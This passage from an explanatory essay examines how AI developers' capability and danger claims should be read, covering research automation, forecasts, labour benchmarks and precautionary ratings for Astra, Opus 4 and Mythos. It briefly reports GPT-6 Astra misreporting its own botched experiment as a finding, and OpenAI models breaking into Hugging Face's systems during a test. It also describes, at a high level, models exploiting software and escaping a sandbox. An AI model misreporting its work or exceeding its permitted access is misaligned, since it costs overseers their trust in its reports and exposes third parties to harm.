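The real shift was surely less extreme. But OpenAI's September post listed monitoring runs among the uses that had grown notably since January, so some of the improvement probably came from researchers learning what to delegate. That also benefits a laboratory, but it is not evidence that the model became more capable.

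The 46% also shows how much harder real assignments can be than test tasks of the same length. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes on METR's tests. By October 2026 OpenAI's agents were several generations newer than o3, yet they finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them.

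OpenAI's researchers still valued the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Such answers show how much people want the tools, but METR's first trial is a reason not to treat them as measurements of speed. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

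Anthropic publishes a different measure, which is not directly comparable with the 46%. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude.

### Sceptics' predictions

Sceptics have also made predictions that failed. In November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao said of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least." If "several" means three or more, his prediction covered the period to at least November 2027. Epoch AI later added a still harder tier, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on it.

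Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, attached probabilities to a forecast in November 2021. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the contest's hardest problem. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard by solving five of the six problems, but missed the last and hardest. The Brier score, where lower is better, is therefore

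(0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85 for the medal

(0.04 − 0)² ≈ 0.002 for the hardest problem

The same forecaster did very badly on one wording of a question about the same contest and very well on the other. One miss at 8% does not prove poor calibration.

In a third case, AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5* admits that its writer was "profoundly wrong" to believe that feats like those of Claude Fable 5 would require AGI. The writer could have saved the prediction by declaring that AGI had arrived, but declined to on the grounds that AGI should mean everyone's life is completely upended. The writer had also expected a big boost to GDP, though not necessarily by then, and found that it was lagging. A person who underestimates what models will be able to do can still expect them to change the economy too soon.

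| Prediction | Deadline | A reading on which it held | A reading on which it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | September 2025 | At Anthropic, by Amodei's account | Across the software industry |
| An automated research intern (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Able to do well-defined tasks under human direction | Usually finishes a day's task unaided |
| The hardest FrontierMath problems resist AI (Tao) | November 2027 or later | None | Models score close to 100% |
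| No gold-level AI at the Olympiad, 92% likely (Christiano) | July 2025 | The hardest problem remained unsolved | Two systems reached the gold standard |

The four cases are too few, and too famous, to show whether developers or sceptics are better calibrated. But they show that whoever interprets a prediction afterwards can often choose whether it counts as correct. OpenAI and Amodei both chose readings that favoured them. Publishing the definition and the required success rate with the prediction would have prevented this.

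### Paid work outside the laboratory

The Remote Labor Index tests models on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good. When the index came out in late 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from mid-2026, reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

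Part of the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from a better harness. The newer models could operate graphical programs and had up to 24 hours per project, and a separate critic agent sent their work back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. These conditions are closer to how a business would use a model, but they make it hard to tell how much of the increase is due to the models.

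OpenAI presented GPT-5.2 as surpassing industry professionals on GDPval, but the model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare a model's work with a professional's, so the difference comes largely from the assignments. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides from a self-contained brief, while many of the index's freelance projects require a 3D model, a film or a sound recording. A claim that a model outperforms professionals should therefore specify the kind of work.

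The models' success rate on the index stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a human needed for a project increased. Models could do some artwork in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. So a forecast that AI will soon handle "week-long tasks" may hold for coding but mean little for other jobs.

The project also shows the danger of automatic grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match the human verdicts on four earlier models, whose automation rate averaged 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

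| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three. One reason is that judging the work takes the same skills as doing it. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

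This also matters for OpenAI's research figures, because its September post used an AI classifier to determine which tasks counted as successes. OpenAI included only tasks whose outcomes it could verify, which should help. But if the classifier is more likely to count a failure as a success when the model is newer, some of the measured progress is not real.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

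Epoch AI tested models on work that its employees do. Stewart reported that in October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected the models' work on every task or sent it back for revision, and that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so the 65% figure doesn't mean they did 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A hurried reader could easily have believed the result, and the harm would then go far beyond the time needed to redo the experiment.

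Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index.

The test is biased towards this verdict. Epoch had earlier removed a task that asked for a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes every task that a model masters, models will always appear unable to do the work. The removed tasks are as important a measure of automation as the score on the remaining ones.

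### Early testers and GPT-6.2 Astra

When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised "a new standard for professional work" and "professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch's result conflicts with the second phrase, at least for one research group's work, but it can't refute the claim outright because OpenAI did not say which industry's standards it meant.

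In an early review, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. A company that bought the model for its overall rank and used it mainly to write code could be badly disappointed. The ranking also depends on the choice of fields. The benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology. Kan and colleagues picked fields where they expect the most advanced models to be worth the most, and left out others, such as government and real estate.

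Readers can also learn from reviews whether an improvement is noticeable in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thought Fable 5.2 was worth using for very hard, long or complex tasks, but not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. A higher benchmark score cannot show this, because a test hard enough to separate two models may contain nothing that a typical customer does. Reviewers also notice cluttered charts, unclear writing and slow responses, which don't affect the score on a test that grades only the final answer.

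But reviews have their own biases. Testers who want early access to the next model have a reason to review this one favorably. They are also often programmers who use AI all day and get more out of a new model than most customers would. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, Latent Space, which had used more than 20 billion tokens of it in advance, described it as one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". That verdict may have been sincere, but it had no comparison group, and sincere users can be wrong, as the developers in METR's study were.

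Testimonials in launch posts are even weaker evidence. OpenAI quoted the company behind Devin, a coding agent, saying Astra had achieved the best results on the company's internal testing benchmark. The company was adding Astra to Devin that day, and outsiders could not run the benchmark. Mowshowitz thought the testimonials for Fable 5.2 were written by AI, though more substantial than earlier ones.

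Critical reviewers can be biased too. A harsh verdict attracts readers, and people who publish a benchmark benefit when its results differ from everyone else's. Praise or criticism is most useful when it names a task and describes what the model did, as in Epoch's account of the failed pilot experiment, because other users can then try something similar.

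## How developers decide to call a model dangerous

Developers also test whether a new model could help someone carry out a serious attack, and they publish a verdict with the launch. Some verdicts are based on a dangerous ability that testers saw, while others mean only that the tests left too much doubt to call the model safe.

### From a threshold to safeguards

The leading developers set out their procedure in advance in a safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, lists the capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. One is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

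Anthropic first checked whether each new model was notably more capable than the last one to go through full testing. If so, the company ran the full tests and tried to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it could not show this, it had to treat the model as having reached the threshold. That meant adding the stronger safeguards and then checking that the model did not also need the next level up.

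This procedure requires developers to apply safeguards unless they can show that a model is safe. A model can therefore trigger safeguards because it is dangerous, or because the tests are too weak to show that it isn't. With poor tests, developers apply safeguards more often, even if the models are no more dangerous.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults OpenAI for not explaining what criteria the group uses to determine a model's risk level.

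Turning test scores into a verdict takes some of that judgement. OpenAI's rough mark for High on several of its biology tests is the score that about 80% of human experts fail to beat. For some newer tests it surveyed 14 outside experts, and it admits that choosing a mark was difficult. OpenAI must also decide how to score refusals. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions with a mark of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, a raw score of 63%. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, because a refusal can hide knowledge that a determined user might extract, and this raised the score to 90%. Leaving out the 16 refusals would also have put Astra above the mark, with 38 out of 44, or 86%.

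Crossing a threshold doesn't mean a model is likely to cause harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that thresholds mostly measure whether harm is possible, and often leave out circumstances outside the model, such as the attackers a society faces.

### Findings and precautions

A measured finding is a claim that a model has a dangerous ability, made because testers saw the model demonstrate it. A precautionary classification treats a model as having passed a threshold because the tests could not rule out that it had.

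In Astra's system card, OpenAI concluded that the model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, after its staff watched it break into real software. In biology, OpenAI wrote that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" because it scored above the cutoffs on three of four written tests. OpenAI thought two of those three tests might have become too easy to be informative, and said that laboratory studies with people might change the conclusion.

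The difference is easy to miss even in OpenAI's own summary. The chapter on these tests opens by stating that OpenAI "determined that Astra reaches" Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, so anyone who stops reading there will take both as findings.

If a developer reports that a model has a dangerous ability and the model lacks it, the report is false. But "we cannot rule it out" describes the state of the evidence, so later proof that the model was harmless doesn't make it false. It is false only if the developer already had enough evidence to rule the ability out. Headlines usually have room only for a statement about the model, not one about the evidence.

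### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose that safeguards cost C and that releasing a dangerous model without them would cost L. If the model has probability p of being dangerous, the expected loss without safeguards is p × L. Safeguards are worth applying when that exceeds their cost:

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

With C = 1 and L = 20, the trigger is 5%, assuming safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevent only half, the trigger doubles to 10%.

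If a well-calibrated developer acts when the probability of danger is right at the 5% trigger, the danger will be absent 19 times out of 20. Some models will be well above the trigger, so the overall share of unnecessary alarms will be lower. But even if the models that set off alarms have an average probability of danger of 20%, four in five alarms will be unnecessary.

An unnecessary alarm is therefore weak evidence of hype. Imagine a careful developer that raises alarms about models with a 5% chance of being dangerous, and an alarmist one that raises them at 1%. The careful developer's alarms prove unnecessary 95% of the time and the alarmist's 99% of the time. A reader who starts out undecided between the two, and then sees one unnecessary alarm, should put the chance that the developer is alarmist at

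0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

If a reader starts out thinking a developer is 50% likely to be careless, ten unnecessary alarms in a row would raise that estimate only to about 60%. A false finding is much stronger evidence. If a careful developer's findings are wrong 10% of the time and a careless developer's are wrong half the time, a single false finding raises the estimate from 50% to 83%.

Developers could also use the rule to justify almost any alarm, because outsiders can't see the probability behind it. When OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it gave no number. The phrase is consistent with a 2% chance or a 60% one, so nobody can compute a Brier score for it. Outsiders can check whether the developer gave anything up to take precautions, since a developer that sacrifices nothing has reason to issue a warning at any probability. They can also check whether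 it later reported how the question was settled. A year without an attack doesn't settle it, because the safeguards may have prevented one.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019, but released only the smallest of four versions. That version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the full model had 1.5 billion. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*, OpenAI held back the larger versions because it was concerned about misuse, and it wanted to learn from the small ones first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project, calls this staged release. (Anthropic also restricted a model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026, as Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests*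 (2026) recounts.)

When OpenAI warned about GPT-2 in February 2019, it had no capability threshold to apply, because it first published its Preparedness Framework almost five years later. Outsiders could test the public versions, but not the full model that the warning was about. In August 2019, after releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI planned to release the full model within months unless it saw misuse or its research partners found a reason not to.

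OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10.

| Version (parameters) | Credibility score |
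|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The misuse finding could only cover the smaller versions, because the largest was not yet public. But the largest version's text was only slightly more credible than that of a version already public, so releasing it probably added little risk. By then, other groups had also released larger language models.

Delaying the full GPT-2 model looks unnecessary in hindsight, at least for the harms OpenAI could observe. It wasn't necessarily a bad decision, since the delay lasted only nine months and produced some evidence. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised OpenAI's intent but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes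 research and that OpenAI was creating one. Creating such an example has value even if GPT-2 was harmless, but that reason for withholding the model is separate from whether GPT-2 was dangerous.

The Verge's 2019 headline, *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share*, presented a concern about possible misuse as a judgment that the model itself was dangerous. The line below it quoted the finding of no strong evidence of misuse. Together, the two lines suggest that OpenAI had claimed as fact that the model was dangerous and then found that it wasn't.

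### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These included separate AI models that monitored conversations and blocked help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required these safeguards, and that it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

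As evidence for the decision, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests that stand in for weapons work. Some of the outside experts who tested it for dangerous abilities also said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, did not come close to the threshold.

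According to the same report, Anthropic had partly made the decision in advance. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put its next most advanced model under stronger protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before it needed them, and to start improving them early. The public could therefore learn less about Opus 4 from the switch to ASL-3 than it seemed, and the test results are better evidence.

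Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described the announcement as "Claude 4 Opus reaching ASL-3" and gave Anthropic's caveat in the next sentence. The shorthand is misleading because ASL-3 was a standard for safeguards, which Anthropic had met. Nobody had established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began the next month and tested whether models of that period helped beginners. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that together model the production of a virus. The trial randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the usual safety filters. Four of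 the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

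The trial's results make a very large effect on the average beginner unlikely, but they don't show whether Opus 4 met Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic set the threshold at "significantly help" without giving a number, so even a precise estimate of 1.4 would not have settled the question. The researchers also warn against using their volunteers, mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in using AI, to judge the worst case.

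Anthropic also could not tell whether its models posed a high biological risk. In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described this as a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic later had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.5 needed protections stronger than ASL-3. It kept the model at ASL-3, which Mowshowitz called "a non-trivial decision" in *Claude Opus 4.5*.

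Anthropic learned that it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, and under the C/L rule a low cost justifies acting on a small probability. By 2026 the company had judged that a later model, Fable 5.1, could give roughly the kind of help that the 2025 threshold described. If that judgement is right, the precaution for Opus 4 came at most a little over a year early.

### Astra's Critical rating

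On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Hardened systems have extra protection against attack. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

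OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinions, and it published no scores. Outsiders had little evidence besides the company's statements and actions. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) left out the uncertainty. The article quoted the words "cannot rule out" in its first sentence, but then referred to "critical" as a designation, which OpenAI had not yet given the model.

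As a precaution, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, was still holding back its largest planned training run, and was using about 20% extra computing power to monitor the models it was running. Astra's possible rating was only part of the reason for these measures. OpenAI imposed the two-week pause in response to a separate incident, in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

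On 1 September, 25 days after the first statement, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new version of the test from recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the new version too, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

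OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

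This is a measured finding of a kind OpenAI did not have in early August, and Fortune (2026) could accurately report that Astra met the threshold. But the rating describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, not what ordinary customers get. OpenAI released Astra two days later with extra safeguards and at first limited its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

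An outside test supports much of OpenAI's conclusion, but not all of it. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

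Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, its highest effort setting and up to 64 helper agents, and the two companies may not mean the same thing by "hardened". Failing all seven challenges is also weak evidence of inability. If the seven are typical of such targets, the result is consistent with a true success rate as high as 35%.

It is still unclear whether Astra can attack "many" critical systems, as OpenAI's definition requires. The definition gives no number, and OpenAI described successful attacks on two hardened systems. The public evidence shows that Astra can attack some well-protected software on its own, which Sol seldom managed in these tests. OpenAI had to judge whether that was enough and decided in favour of stronger safeguards, so its finding is still partly precautionary.

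## Claude Mythos Preview and the claim of thousands of software flaws

On 7 April 2026, four months before OpenAI's first warning about Astra, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview with a similar warning. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and it declined to make the model generally available. Outsiders can check much of what Anthropic reported, because they can reproduce a flaw, rate its severity and see whether anyone fixes it.

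A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Specialists rate the severity of vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical. Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after a piece of software, and patches are the corrections they publish.

### What Anthropic claimed in April

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published on launch day, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Their examples included a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a popular video library. Finding an old flaw in heavily tested code is good evidence of skill, but the flaw isn't necessarily dangerous. The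 researchers wrote that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

The researchers ran each program in isolation and asked copies of the model to look for a vulnerability, each starting on a different file. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and interesting. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, revealed the old bug and produced several dozen other findings.

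The claim of "thousands" of high- and critical-severity flaws was an extrapolation from 198 of the model's reports that professional reviewers had checked. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. If those results held for the remaining findings, Carlini and colleagues wrote, those findings would include over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

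With 198 reports, the random error in the 89% is only about 4 points either way. Selection is a bigger problem, because Anthropic sent the most severe findings to reviewers first, and these may not resemble the rest. The 98% within one level of the model's rating also supports the claim less than it seems to, because it can include flaws that reviewers lowered from high to medium, which no longer count as serious.

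Maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic kept most details secret to avoid helping attackers. It instead published hashes, short digital fingerprints of the secret reports. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check it against its hash. A match proves that Anthropic had written the report by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

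Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before other companies had similar models. Its main worry was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, rather than the number of flaws, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts.

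Some readers took the announcement as a sign of superintelligence, which Anthropic had not claimed. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman's reaction: "Superintelligent A.I. is arriving faster than anticipated, at least in this area".

### The missing error rate

Heidy Khlaaf, formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI and now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given a false-positive rate. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* also quotes her complaint that keeping the model private made it harder for experts to validate the claims. These omissions were a good reason to call the claim unproven, but they did not show that it was false.

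Anthropic had given some information about false positives for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Many of its examples were of this kind, and a standard tool detects them very reliably. Carlini and colleagues reported no false positives in FFmpeg so far. Anthropic had earlier sent Firefox's maintainers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all of them proved real. But these results don't show how often Mythos Preview is wrong about flaws that no tool can confirm, such as a mistake in the rules for who may log in.

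The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie raised the same problem in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, which compared the announcement to a highlight reel. They cited research on similar models, which found that a model able to detect nearly every real bug also reported plausible flaws in code that was already correct. Skilled people still need to sort the output of such a model. Schneier and Lie nevertheless regarded Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos Preview back as evidence of seriousness.

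### Was Mythos better than other models?

Schneier and Lie also reported that Aisle, a security company, had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. Gary Marcus similarly argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could do a fair amount of what Mythos did, though "in a simplified preparation". How much this matters depends on how the task was simplified, because recognising a flaw in a short, preselected extract is much easier than finding it among thousands of files.

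Marcus also objected that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing turned off. A sandbox stops a compromised program from harming the rest of a computer, so an attack that works without one may fail against an ordinary user. This is a good reason not to treat the 181 Firefox exploits as 181 usable attacks. But Carlini and colleagues reported a separate case in which the model got past a browser's sandbox. Marcus also argued that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models overall. That could be true even if it was far better at building exploits, which was the ability that worried Anthropic.

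By June, Schneier had become more critical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. These are reasons for doubt, but if Anthropic's data are too incomplete to show that Mythos is better, they can't support a flat denial either.

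### One finding in curl

Unlike the other critics, Daniel Stenberg had a Mythos report on his own software. He is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In May someone with access to the model scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for him. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl up 2026 summary* that the report listed five vulnerabilities that the AI itself had labelled "confirmed". After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low severity. Three others concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug.

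Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model "was primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier AI tools. He qualified that verdict, saying that it covered one piece of software, that hardly any of the roughly 20 ordinary bugs in the report were false alarms, and that all modern AI models were now good at finding flaws.

Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Because so many of the easier flaws were gone, a low count is weak evidence of how Mythos would do on typical software. But a later curl release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, all of low or medium severity, which SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes to a community effort that followed the Mythos report. Even if one of the 18 was the flaw Mythos found, its scan had probably missed most of the rest.

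Then on 15 September Luna Tong, an Anthropic employee, reported a much more serious flaw to curl, found using OSS Scanner, Anthropic's new service for checking open-source software. Stenberg's team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high severity and brought its next release forward by two weeks. It was curl's first high-severity flaw since October 2023, although Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely in practice. The discovery shows that Anthropic's tools could find a serious flaw in code that many people and other AI tools had examined. It isn't direct evidence about Mythos Preview, because Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model the scanner uses.

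In November the same scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes how the team assessed them.

| The curl team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. Stenberg judged the reports to be high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. His team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% isn't directly comparable with earlier results.

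### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out attacks, which is relevant to Anthropic's reason for withholding it. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level.

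The institute also built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

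Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. The six-step lead suggests a substantial improvement, but a smaller one than the gap of 181 exploits to two in Anthropic's Firefox test suggests. A model gets credit for each step it completes in the institute's simulation, while an exploit either works or doesn't, so a moderate gain in ability can turn near-total failure into frequent success on the Firefox test.

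The targets were easy in important ways, with no defenders watching the network and no defensive software. The model was also not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least "small, weakly defended" company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to a striker scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

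The April tests may have understated what the model could do. The institute stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, when results were still improving. Mythos also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported that the institute had seen Mythos complete both simulations, which no earlier model had done. This removed one of the limits found in April, but the caveat about undefended targets still applied.

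### From candidate to patch

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, supplied the error rate that critics had asked for, but only for the most important findings. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and Anthropic itself in a few cases, had assessed 1,752 of those. Of the 1,752, they found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, including 1,094 (62.4%) that they also judged high or critical.

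The April severity results did not hold up in May. In April, reviewers gave flaws exactly the same rating as the model 89% of the time. In May, only 1,094 of the 1,587 real flaws, or 69%, stayed anywhere in the high or critical range.

Anthropic applied the new rate to everything the model had rated high or critical:

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

It reported the estimate of 3,870 serious flaws as "nearly 3,900." The estimate assumes that the 4,450 unassessed findings resemble the assessed ones, which may be wrong. But "thousands" would still be accurate with 2,000 serious flaws, and reaching that total would require only 906 of the unassessed findings, or about one in five, to be serious.

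This covers only Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. The company wrote that its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own systems. Outsiders cannot inspect the reports behind most of that total, although Anthropic gave a few examples. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the increase may not be due to the change of model alone.

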